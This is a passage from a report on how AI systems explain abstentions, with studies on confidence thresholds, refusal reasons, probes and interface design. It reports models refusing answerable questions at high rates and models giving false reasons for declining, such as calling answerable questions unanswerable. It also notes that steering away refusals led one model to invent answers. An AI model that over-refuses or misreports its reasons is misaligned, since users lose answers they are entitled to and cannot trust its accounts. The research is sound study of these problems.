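Zheng and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a display that shows which parts of a recommendation reflect the user's preferences, which requirements the system has checked, and which conclusions rest on assumptions. For the tenant, it might read: "You told me the flat is in city A. I found the date on the city's housing page. I have not checked whether your building is exempt." They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make people even less likely to examine it.

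The list of checked requirements is useful only if the checks took place and worked. A model that overlooks the two-week delivery could also write "installation deadline checked", and people would then have even less reason to check for themselves. If software can reliably detect that the delivery is too late, it should correct the recommendation before anyone sees it. Zheng and colleagues also suggest extra automatic checks on whatever a system has asked about, because people are most likely to miss errors there. Users would have no extra work, though they might have to wait.

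The list of open matters is harder to replace, because it can point users to facts that only they know. It also needs limits, because almost any legal answer depends on possible exemptions, later amendments and the wording of the lease, and a tenant who sees all of these listed every time will probably stop reading.

The display is worth reading only if errors waste enough time. Suppose the system is wrong 10% of the time, users accept 52% of its wrong answers, and each accepted error wastes an hour. The average loss is then 0.1 × 0.52 × 60 minutes, or about 3 minutes per answer. A display that takes 10 seconds to read would save time overall if it prevented more than about 5% of those errors. If each error wasted only a minute, the average loss would be about 3 seconds, and the display would take longer to read than it saved even if it prevented every error.

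Explanations take time to read, and they can also make a system harder to use. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026), seven people used a laptop adviser that could explain its ranking on request. Several valued the explanation in principle, yet it caused the most severe usability problem in the study. The study is too small to show how common these problems are, but it gives a reason to test a display of open matters with users before adding it to every answer.

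Zheng and colleagues also suggest asking a second question after the answer, to make people compare the answer with their requirements. For example, the system could ask the tenant, "Was your building finished before the cut-off date in the law?" Answering would take more effort than reading a note, but the question is harder to skip, and the reply could show that the cap does not apply to the flat.

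## Can a system give the true reason for not answering?

Asking the tenant when the building was finished helps only if the tenant can find out. If neither the tenant nor the available documents can provide the missing information, the system should abstain. If it says only "I can't answer that", the tenant won't know what to do next, because the best next step depends on why the system declined.

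### What each reason lets the user do

| Reason | What the system might display | What the tenant could do |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | "I found no page that gives the date." | Phone the housing office or upload the council's letter |
| Conflicting evidence | "Two official pages give different dates." | Open both and find out which is current |
| False premise | "This city has no rent cap." | Check that claim, then ask what other limits apply |
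| Unknowable answer | "Nobody knows yet whether the council will lower the cap next year." | Stop searching and plan for both outcomes |
| Low confidence | "I have a date from memory, but it may be wrong." | Ask for the date anyway and check it, or request a search |

The tenant can verify some of these reasons more fully than others. A log can show that a search returned no page with a date, but not that no such page exists. The tenant can confirm that two pages conflict by opening both, but cannot check a claim about the system's confidence. "Nobody knows" is a much stronger claim than "I don't know" because it implies that looking elsewhere is pointless.

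A policy refusal calls for a different response from the user. If the tenant asks how to withhold rent and the company's rules forbid legal advice, no extra document would change the outcome, so the tenant needs another adviser or a question the rules allow. When the system displays "I can't help with that" both for a forbidden topic and for a missing date, some tenants will look for documents that make no difference, and others will give up on a question they could settle with one phone call.

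*Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" to cover policy refusals too. It proposes an ideal system that declines to answer if any of three checks fails: whether the question has an answer, whether the model is confident enough, and whether the question and reply respect values such as safety and privacy. Software built this way could record which check failed and show it to the user, whereas a model that simply generates "I don't know" as text leaves no such record.

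### How confident a system should be before it answers

Low confidence is a reason to abstain only in relation to some threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost c, and abstaining be worth 0. If the system has a probability p of being right, the expected value of answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when p is greater than c / (1 + c). If a wrong date would harm the tenant three times as much as a right date would help, c is 3 and the system should answer only when its confidence exceeds 75%. The threshold is 50% if the harm equals the benefit and 90% if the harm is nine times as great. A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank sets c to zero, so a model maximises its score by always guessing.

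Abstaining can also inconvenience the tenant, who then has to look elsewhere. If that inconvenience counts as −0.2 on the same scale, the threshold becomes (c − 0.2) / (1 + c), which is 70% when c is 3.

The rule also works only if the system's confidence is calibrated. If a system answers whenever it reports 80% confidence, but those answers are right only 65% of the time, each has an expected value of 0.65 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.4, and users would be better off if it abstained.

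A full account of a decision based on this rule gives both the system's confidence and its threshold, as in "I am 70% confident, and I answer only above 75%." The developer chooses the threshold without knowing what is at stake for each user. A curious tenant might want the date at 70% confidence, while one about to refuse a rent increase might not want it even at 80%. Showing both numbers with the tentative date would let each tenant apply their own threshold.

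### Whether low confidence really causes abstention

A developer can write the threshold into software, but most models themselves determine whether the answer is "I don't know". Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence influences whether models abstain. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, first had to choose one of four answers to each of 1,000 factual questions, and the researchers recorded how much probability each model gave to its choice. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

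The confidence recorded in the first round predicted which questions a model would decline in the second. Its effect was roughly ten times that of the alternatives tested, such as a question's topic and wording. The models were also asked to say in words how sure they were of their answers. This separate rating helped predict abstention too, but it was worse at identifying wrong answers. When the researchers told the models to abstain below a stated confidence threshold, and varied that threshold, the models used their confidence to apply it.

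The researchers also changed Gemma's internal activations. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence made it abstain less, and subtracting the pattern made it abstain more. The way they built the pattern weakens this evidence. They compared questions on which Gemma strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with questions on which the two were closer. The pattern may therefore partly represent a preference for answering, which would reduce abstention whether or not the pattern also represented confidence.

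"I declined because I wasn't confident enough" is probably a true partial reason in many cases, but a model could easily give a different reason. The instructions in the second round warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. A model that declined because of low confidence could plausibly explain that none of the options was right.

### An extra option that makes models decline

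In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised October 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues tested both the decision to abstain and the reason models give for it. They asked models to judge whether a conclusion was true or false in 1,000 logic questions, each of which gave enough facts to decide. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, all small or inexpensive versions.

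The researchers first offered only "True" and "False", and the models were right 79.4% of the time. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell about 20 points to 59.5%, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the questions. On ordinary four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Next, the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", with rates differing by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention, whatever the word, and that models may be imitating the form of abstention instead of expressing uncertainty. But one model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", which suggests it took the word to mean "Unknown".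 It could do that whether or not it was really uncertain.

The researchers then took the questions on which the models had abstained, removed the third option and asked again. The models got about 66% right. This sounds as though they knew most of the answers, but guessing between true and false would give 50%. If the models knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, their accuracy would be

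k + (1 − k) / 2

Setting this equal to 66% gives k = 32%, so on this account the models knew about a third of the answers they withheld. Results ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on one set of questions, which is no better than chance, to 83.4%.

Ling and colleagues call 32% a strict lower bound, but this assumes that a model either has the knowledge to answer a question or guesses blindly. A model that had weak evidence about every question, and was 66% likely to be right on each, would produce the same result without having that knowledge for any of them. Abstaining could then be sensible. Under the threshold rule, a model that is 66% confident should answer only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about twice the benefit of a right one.

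The models' stated reasons for abstaining are a clearer failure. In another test, the researchers asked the models whether they had abstained because they were unable to answer or because the question was objectively unanswerable. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the models answered that the question was unanswerable. That reason was false each time, because every question had an answer.

The models may have been reporting their real reason, though. In logic problems of this kind, "Unknown" can mean that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof could wrongly decide that none exists, choose "Unknown", and then accurately report that judgement. The models chose "Unknown" more often when a proof needed more steps, which fits this explanation. The follow-up question also offered only two reasons, and neither was "I was unsure" or "you gave me a third option".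 As with other self-reports, the reply alone can't show what caused the choice.

Blaming the question could do harm, whatever the cause. A tenant who reads "the law does not set a start date" will probably stop looking, but one who reads "I could not work out the start date from the law" knows that a housing adviser may be able to find it.

"Unknown" replies were still somewhat informative. The models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time when the facts left the conclusion open and 34.5% of the time when they did not. At those rates, about 71% of "Unknown" replies would be correct if half of all questions were unanswerable, but only about 22% if one in ten were. Most everyday questions probably have answers, so a label such as "this question can't be answered" would often be wrong even if the system detected unanswerable questions fairly well.

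The effect may be smaller in the best systems. In tests of Google's open Gemma models, training to follow instructions made the two smaller versions choose "Unknown" much more often, but made little difference to the two larger ones.

### Answering when no answer is possible

When a system makes the opposite mistake and gives a definite answer to an unanswerable question, there is no abstention to explain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, over 35,000 in total, that a model should not answer outright. The questions involve unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context or unclear intentions. For example, someone gives their dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't state its weight. *AbstentionBench* would count a clarifying question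 here as abstaining.

The models did well on some collections of questions that nobody can answer and poorly on most others. Among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often invented details missing from the question, even in mathematics, where their training made them more accurate.

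The two models' reasoning traces contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. But displaying every doubt would not be a good remedy, because treating those doubts as abstentions also flagged more questions that the model could answer. One model, s1.1, had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length, so doubt in its trace did not reliably indicate a real problem.

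The models in *AbstentionBench* are old, but later research found a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared open reasoning models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering, and this gap was larger than in the instruction-only versions. The reasoning models also wrote long reasoning traces on questions they should have declined.

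Conflicting evidence causes similar trouble. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use retrieved documents, many models relied on one source when the documents contradicted each other. Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction and abstained every time, but it also abstained on an average of 26% of questions it could have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models for both failures at once. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic, each with the option "I abstain from answering". One version of each question included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. A model that abstains because none of the options is right should do so far more often in the second version.

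Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two of the eight models. The models differed much more in how often they abstained when the right answer was available:

| Model or family | Abstained although the right answer was available |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra and Sol | 0.0% and 0.2% |
| Two Gemini models | 6.0% to 6.4% |
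| Three Claude models | 36.1% to 48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions when the right answer was among the options and on about 74% when it was removed. With equal numbers of both versions, only about 54% of its abstentions would be on questions with no right option, barely above the 50% expected if the options had no effect on whether it abstained. If it explained each abstention by writing "none of these answers is correct", the explanation would be false almost half the time.

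The reason "I don't know enough about this" might be true much more often. The questions concern narrow findings, and the models could not consult the papers, so a model might not recognise the right answer when shown it. Declining in that case counts as a false abstention on the benchmark, but a careful person who didn't know the answer would also decline. ChatGPT Astra's caution seems to have helped its accuracy, which was the highest of the eight models on the questions it answered.

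### Declining correctly for the wrong reason

A system can be right to decline but give the wrong reason. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle in which x is a positive number satisfying cos(arctan(x)) = x, and the task is to find x² + y. The puzzle never defines y, so no model can answer it, but x² can be calculated and is about 0.618. A model that declined because it could not determine x would make the right decision, but its explanation would send the user to look for the wrong information.

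Liang and colleagues therefore counted how often a model declined an unanswerable question and, separately, how often it both declined and named what was missing. The last column shows the share of abstentions in which the model gave the right reason.

| Model | Declined | Declined with the right reason | Abstentions with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
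| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9% | 30.7% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 50.1% | 85.8% |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 68.1% | 55.1% | 80.9% |

Qwen2.5 7B abstained nearly as often as DeepSeek-R1, but almost never gave the right reason. With five worked examples in its instructions, it abstained no more often, but the share of unanswerable questions that it declined with the right reason rose from 2.3% to 36.7%. The model could therefore sometimes give the right reason, but had probably needed to see what kind of reason to give.

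Liang and colleagues trained a small model, Abstain-R1, to decline unanswerable questions and say what is wrong with them. They first trained it on examples of good abstentions, then trained it further with rewards for its replies. A reply to an unanswerable question scored 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 if a second model judged that it had named the right problem. A reply to an answerable question scored 1 for the right answer and -1 for declining. The model declined 20.4% of answerable questions when trained with that penalty and 36.2% when trained without it.

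The initial examples improved the model's reasons more than the extra reward for right reasons did. Without the examples, the model still learned to decline 65.1% of unanswerable questions, but gave the right reason for only 8.5%. With the examples but without the extra reward, it gave the right reason for 50.2%, close to the 55.1% it reached with both.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote both the reference reasons and the training examples. This may have raised its own score and that of Abstain-R1, which learned from its style. More importantly, the test checks whether the stated reason is true of the question, not whether it caused the model to decline. A model might decline because a puzzle resembles trick questions from its training, and only then notice that y has no definition. Its explanation would be unfaithful but would still point the user to the missing information.

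### Whether kinds of abstention differ inside the model

A system could give a more faithful reason for abstaining if its activations differed depending on the cause. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa looked for such differences between ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and policy refusals. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in one detail. For ambiguity, they paired a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out with one that specified the 2006 film. For missing knowledge, they paired a question about who wrote an invented novel with one about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. For policy refusals, they paired harmful requests with harmless ones.

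For each kind, they subtracted the model's average activations on the questions it should answer from those on the questions it should not, and they call the result a direction. Adding a direction to the activations in Qwen3-4B's middle layers made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. Random directions had no clear effect.

The researchers compared the three directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Missing knowledge and policy refusals scored 0.19, ambiguity and missing knowledge 0.16, and ambiguity and policy refusals 0.09. Random directions in this model score within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real, though small. The three kinds of abstention seem largely distinct.

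Even a small overlap can visibly change a model's answers. When the researchers asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, the model replied that it was uncertain. When they subtracted the direction for policy refusals, it named an actress who does not exist. Weakening a model's policy refusals in this way might therefore also make it invent more answers.

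The differences between the directions suggest that software might one day distinguish "I don't know" from "I'm not allowed to" by reading activations. Itai and colleagues did not build such software, and they tested only two small models. Their test for missing knowledge used invented people and works, which may produce different activations from a real law that the model never learned. They also did not separate conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence, a difference the tenant would need to know. Some systems can report either problem without estimating confidence, because software checks the documents.

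### How people receive a reason

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how giving a reason for declining to answer affects users. Each of 599 Americans saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with prepared replies. Some participants always got an answer. For others, the system declined two or four of the questions, either without a reason or with a short one. The reason given was either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Half of the remaining replies were right and half were wrong.

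When the system declined two questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with those replies from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When it declined four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Satisfaction did not depend on which of the two reasons people saw. Even 1.91 is low, and people who were given reasons for two declined questions were slightly less satisfied across all 18 replies (3.21) than people who always got an answer (3.38).

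Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with wrong answers than with abstentions, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Based on the reported differences, right answers scored roughly 2.3 points above abstentions and wrong answers roughly 1.6 points above. If a developer used these ratings to set the threshold for answering, the best policy would be never to abstain, however unsure the system was. Nahar and colleagues warn that, for this reason, training on human preferences could teach models to guess.

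People rated the system's answers as no more accurate, and no more confident, when it sometimes declined to answer. This was reasonable, because half of its answers were wrong with or without abstentions. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would come to trust a system whose abstentions removed its worst answers. Abstentions also did not significantly change people's overall opinion of the system, so their annoyance with individual replies may not have affected that opinion.

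The reasons in this study were also scripted, and the researchers rotated them across the questions. No search took place, and every question had a known answer. The results therefore measure how people respond to a reason, not whether a system can give a true one. A false reason might please people just as much. Participants also had no way to act on the reasons they read. "I found conflicting information" is useful to the tenant mainly if it leads them to the two pages and then to the right date. To measure that, researchers would have to compare true reasons with false ones and let people open the pages.

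## How can an interface tie the reason it shows to the actual cause?

A language model will usually give a reason when asked for one, whether or not the reason is true. A developer who wants to show true reasons therefore has to take them from another source, such as a log of events, a rule that software applied, a fixed list of questions the system can answer, or measurements of the model's internal state.

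Suppose the tenant asks "When does the new rent cap take effect?" without naming a city. The cap starts on 1 July in city A, where the tenant lives, and on 1 January in city B. The examples below show the record each design might produce. A line is an event if software logged it, a rule if software applied a stated condition, and an inference if it estimates something that nobody recorded. The details are invented except where a source is named.

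### Showing the log

In the simplest design, the interface copies lines from the software's log. Here the system has searched and answered "1 January".

| Line in the record | Kind |
|---|---|
| Searched for "new rent cap start date" | Event |
| Received five pages | Event |
| City A's housing page failed to load | Event |
| City B's housing page contains "1 January" | Event |

The tenant can find the mistake from the record, even though the record doesn't show why the model searched or how it arrived at 1 January. The query doesn't include a city, the date matches another city's page, and the right page never loaded. The tenant can add the city or open the missing page.

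The lines are reliable only if software copies them directly. If the model writes the summary, it might say "I checked the official site for your city" even if that is false. Software can confirm that city B's page contains the date, but not that the model took the date from there.

The software can easily log every query and page because it already handles them, but an agent that runs 40 searches leaves a record that few people would read. Someone therefore has to choose which lines to display, and leaving out a failed page would make a true record misleading. A developer could set rules for this choice in advance, such as always displaying failed pages and any page with a different date.

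### Showing the rule and its inputs

If a separate component makes the decision by a stated rule, the interface can display that rule and the numbers that went into it. The rule-based version of PassiveQA works this way. Baidya lists its checks in order:

1. Ask if the conflict score for the passages is above 0.70.
2. Abstain if the best passage's relevance score is below 0.35 and fewer than 30% of the question's main words appear in the passages.
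3. Ask if the question's ambiguity score is above 0.45.
4. Abstain if a separate call to the model labels the question unanswerable, or ask if it labels the question unclear.
5. Otherwise, answer.

The ambiguity score is the average of five warning signs: a question of four words or fewer, a pronoun with nothing to refer to, a vague quantity, no named person or place, and a comparison with one side missing. If each sign counts as 0 or 1, the tenant's question scores 0.2, because it shows only one of the five (no name). The record might then be:

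| Line in the record | Kind |
|---|---|
| Conflict is 0.15, which is not above 0.70 | Rule |
| Relevance is 0.91 and all the main words appear, so there is no reason to abstain | Rule |
| Ambiguity is 0.20, which is not above 0.45 | Rule |
| The model judged the question answerable | Inference |
| No check applied, so the system answered | Rule |

The record is faithful because these inputs did determine the decision, but they are poor evidence that the system should have answered. The question lacks the one detail that determines the date, and the ambiguity score gives that gap no more weight than a vague quantity. City B's page scores well for relevance because it contains all the right words. In Baidya's test, which had equal numbers of questions that called for answering, asking and abstaining, this version chose correctly 38% of the time, compared with 33% for always choosing the same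 action. It abstained on only 13.3% of the questions it should have declined.

A badly calibrated score causes the same problem. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence is above 75%, and its confidence in its answer to the tenant is 90%. "Answered because 90% is above 75%" describes exactly what happened. But if only 60% of answers with that score are right, the tenant will trust the date too much. The developer could instead display "In tests, 60% of answers with this score were right." This requires testing the system on questions with known answers, which would also show the developer that the rule lets through answers it was meant to stop.

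An explicit rule also lets software work out what would have changed the decision. "When does it start?" shows three of the five signs and scores 0.6, so the system asks a clarifying question. It could truthfully explain that the question was short, named no place and didn't make clear what "it" was. But "When exactly does it start?" has five words and scores 0.4, so ambiguity would no longer trigger a clarifying question, although the tenant has added nothing useful.

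Simple rules may also make worse decisions than a trained model. Baidya's trained model averaged 55.6 out of 100 across the three actions and the rules averaged 35.3, though they were tested on different sets. But no short rule explains the trained model's choices. A developer could let the model decide most cases and keep fixed rules for conditions that software can detect reliably, such as a failed search or a reached usage limit.

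### Answering only questions the system can express

Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, proposes a stricter design, based on a system Wu led at Apple between 2021 and 2024 that let sales staff question a database in everyday language. When a language model writes the database query itself, a mistake can produce a wrong total that looks just like a right one. Wu's principle is that a component that can invent things may influence which question the system answers, but never the value it returns.

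The design divides the work into four roles. For the rent-cap question, they would work like this:

- The interpreter extracts what the tenant has specified (a rent cap and a start date) and leaves the city blank.
- The elicitor chooses what to ask next, such as "Which city?"
- The grounder checks whether the details match a question the system can answer. It must return a complete question or report failure, and may not settle for an approximation.
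- The compiler turns the complete question into a database query, and always produces the same query for the same question.

A language model can fill the first two roles, because the tenant can see and correct its mistakes before any date appears. The grounder and compiler must be ordinary software that generates nothing. After the grounder runs and before the compiler starts, the system restates the question and waits for the tenant to agree.

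| Line in the record | Kind |
|---|---|
| Interpreted the request as "When does the rent cap in [city] take effect?" | Inference |
| The city was missing, so the system asked for it | Rule |
| The tenant entered "city A" and confirmed the full question | Event |
| The fixed query for this question looked up city A's start date | Rule |
| The table returned 1 July | Event |

The only inference is the interpretation of the tenant's words, which the tenant has confirmed. Wu calls the way this system declines "structural abstention". If the tenant asks whether the cap covers a lease signed last year, and nobody has prepared that kind of question, the system has no query to run. "I can't match this to a question I can answer" is then the real reason for declining, unlike the false claims in Ling and colleagues' experiments that a question was unanswerable. However, the match could also fail because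 the interpreter misread the tenant's words, and the tenant would have no complete question to check.

The system could also detect requests with no correct answer. In Wu's example, a user asks for sales from two overlapping categories of store, so adding the two totals would count some stores twice. The software detects the overlap and asks the user to choose one category. A model writing its own query might instead return a plausible but inflated total.

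The system will still return a wrong date without warning if someone connects a question to the wrong column or forgets to update the table when the law changes. Wu also acknowledges that users may confirm a question carelessly. Confirming the question might even make the date itself seem checked, since people looked less closely at recommendations after answering clarifying questions. If a language model words the final reply, software should insert the date so that the model cannot change it.

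The main drawback is limited coverage. Wu's system had a few thousand question templates, each prepared by hand. The design suits only settings where the same kinds of question recur, users can't check the query, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. A city housing service might meet these conditions, but a general chatbot would not. Wu suggests passing other questions to a generative system, in which case the interface would need to show which answers came from the more reliable template system.

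Wu's paper excludes data on accuracy, speed and use. The team also did not count how often the system answered, asked for more detail or declined. Wu acknowledges that the central claim, that visible refusals are better than errors nobody notices, is untested. A direct test would give people the same questions on both kinds of system and count how many errors they noticed.

The project later moved to an agent that could call tools and handle more kinds of questions. The agent still left the arithmetic to the database, and its tool calls provided a partial log, but it could take different steps each time it was asked the same question.

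### Showing the model's internal state

An interface can also display estimates of the model's internal state. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel showing how the model appears to represent the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To get each reading, the software adds a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and applies a probe to the model's activations at that point.

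The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations written by language models. With 19 real users, the probes' readings for age, gender and education matched what the users had reported about themselves 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

These figures measure whether the readings correctly described the user, but an incorrect reading can still accurately reflect what the model has assumed about the user. For example, one man received suggestions for dresses while the panel showed him as female. That reading was consistent with the model's behaviour and probably helped him understand the suggestions.

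Users could also change the readings. When one participant lowered the setting for socioeconomic status, a 10-day Maldives itinerary shrank to 8 days. This is evidence that the model's internal representation of a user affects its answers. However, the display and the controls used different probes, because the control probes were better at changing the model's replies. A control's effect therefore doesn't prove that the displayed reading caused the original reply.

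Two later dashboards measured traits of the chatbot instead of the user. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, gave people who were designing a chatbot a chart of traits such as empathy, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Their follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), updated the chart during the conversation. For each trait, the researchers calculated a direction v in the same way as Itai and colleagues, from replies that expressed the trait and replies that expressed its opposite. In the later version, the score for the current activations a is

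s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

This example uses two numbers, though real activations contain thousands. If v is (2, 0) and a is (1, 3), the score is (1 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 4 = 0.5. The 3 has no effect because it lies in a direction unrelated to the trait.

To check the scores, the researchers had another model write instructions that called for different levels of each trait. They then measured how much variation the scores and the requested levels shared, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the 2025 version, this was 0.73 to 0.90 for five of the eight traits but only 0.34 for making things up, the trait that matters most to the tenant. The 2026 version reached at least 0.90 on all six of its traits, which no longer included making things up.

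The 2025 chart raised trust among the 80 participants but did not change how often they revised their chatbot's instructions. In the 2026 experiment, with 246 people, participants who saw a chart were better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behaviour, by about a third of a standard deviation, and were less overconfident in their predictions. The updating chart worked better than a fixed one. These results concern a chatbot's manner, so they don't show that such a chart would help people find wrong answers.

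For the tenant, a dashboard of this kind might track which city the model was treating as relevant. No such dashboard appears to exist, but its record might be:

| Line in the record | Kind |
|---|---|
| The model's state resembles its state on questions about city B (this reading is right in 78% of tests) | Inference |
| The tenant changed the city to A, and the software altered the model's activations | Event |
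| The new reply gives 1 July | Event |

The first line should remain an inference even if the probe is very accurate. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes in live systems, notes that a probe can learn to do a task itself instead of reading the result from the model. A probe might recognise city B from traces of the retrieved text that had no influence on the answer. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, make a similar point about hiring, where finding that a model has detected an applicant's background doesn't show that it used that information. They also warn that describing activations as what a model "believes" or "wants" encourages people to see intentions in statistical patterns.

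Only someone with access to the model's activations can build such a display, and a new model may need new probes. Five of TalkTuner's 19 users felt uneasy about seeing the model's estimates of them, and seven raised privacy concerns. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had represented them correctly, although a correct guess at someone's age is little evidence that the rent-cap date is right. Huang and colleagues list 11 interfaces for working with models' internals, of which only TalkTuner and the two trait dashboards are meant for ordinary users.

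### Whether to show the reason at all

A displayed reason is useful if it changes what the tenant does next. If it shows that the question didn't name the city, the tenant can add it. If it shows that the right page failed to load, the tenant can open that page instead of rereading the answer. If it shows that the system can't answer questions about old leases, the tenant can stop rephrasing and phone the housing office.

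But reasons take effort to read and clutter the page, and even a true statement can raise expectations too far. Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested this in spring 2024 with 199 computer science students (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*). Before using a chatbot tutor, some students saw its full instructions, some a summary of its goals and restrictions, and others an unrelated text. Neither disclosure changed how well students did on the first problem. Students who saw either disclosure expected the tutor to be more helpful, but their ratings fell further after using it (by 1.28 points out of 7, compared with 0.83). The tutor often gave poor advice on this problem, and students' marks fell slightly while their confidence rose. Confidence rose less among those who had seen the full instructions, so that disclosure may have had some benefit.

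An interface can also hide doubtful content. Do and Geyer (2025) tested this in *Hide or Highlight* with 148 IBM employees. Each participant read four AI-written biographies of little-known people, in which 43% of the factual claims were false on average. Participants then judged whether a statement about each biography's subject was correct, and could open the Wikipedia article to check.

| What happened to the false content | Trust (out of 5) | Statements judged correctly |
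|---|---|---|
| Shown without any marking | 3.22 | 78% |
| Highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Shown, with the true content highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Removed, leaving a "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| Replaced with something vaguer | 3.87 | 90% |

Trust was significantly higher in both groups that did not see the false content than in the other three. These two groups also judged significantly more statements correctly than the people who saw the false content highlighted, but not significantly more than those who saw it unmarked.

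The higher trust was reasonable because the answers were more accurate. But human annotators had identified the false claims, and a live system would have to estimate which claims were false. The average biography contained 34 claims, about 15 of them false. If a detector caught 80% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 20% of the true ones, removing everything it flagged would leave about 18 claims, 3 of them false. The answer would be more accurate, but it would be missing about 4 true claims, and readers might be less suspicious of the remaining errors.

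The judgement scores also favour hiding, because once a false claim had disappeared from the biography, participants no longer had that text as a reason to accept it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they became better at finding errors that remain visible. Changing a wrong "1 January" to "next year" might make the sentence true, but it wouldn't answer the tenant's question.

Such results might persuade a company that measures success by user trust to hide doubts. The commercial case for doing so is less clear than the trust scores suggest, because Do and Geyer found no significant difference in how much people wanted to use the system.

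EU law does little to counter this pressure in ordinary question answering. The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated content so that software can detect it. Neither duty covers why a system searched, asked a clarifying question or declined to answer. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions with such effects. Telling a tenant when a rent cap starts is not normally a decision of either kind. If a housing authority used the same model to decide whether the tenant qualified for rent support, one or both rights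 might apply.

### Giving detail on demand

An interface can reduce clutter by showing one short line and letting users open the full record. Huang and colleagues recommend this approach, called progressive disclosure, and cite research in which explanations worked particularly well when users asked for them or when something unexpected happened. Do and Geyer similarly suggest letting people hover over an answer to see what the system has hidden.

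Few people may open the record, just as few opened the source links in earlier experiments. The interface should therefore show anything that could change the tenant's actions without requiring a click. For example, "This date is for city B. City A's page did not load" is a more useful first line than "Searched five pages". The query and the rule's inputs can go behind a click, while readings of the model's internal state may be more useful to the developer.

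Microsoft publishes a gallery of designs meant to encourage appropriate reliance, including hedged wording, highlighted uncertainty and explanations that help users check an answer. In one example, a critique of a list of 18 words that should be in alphabetical order points out that "evolve" belongs after "estimate", which a reader can quickly confirm. Many of the designs help people judge the answer rather than see what caused it. The gallery includes general warnings that content may be inaccurate alongside designs that researchers have tested, so inclusion doesn't prove that a design works.

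One of Microsoft's guidelines is to match the precision of the interface's language to the system's performance. If a system can separate its stronger answers from its weaker ones but cannot estimate the exact chance of an error, "check this date" is a better label than "82% confident". A log can be more precise because the software can record exactly which query it sent and which page failed.
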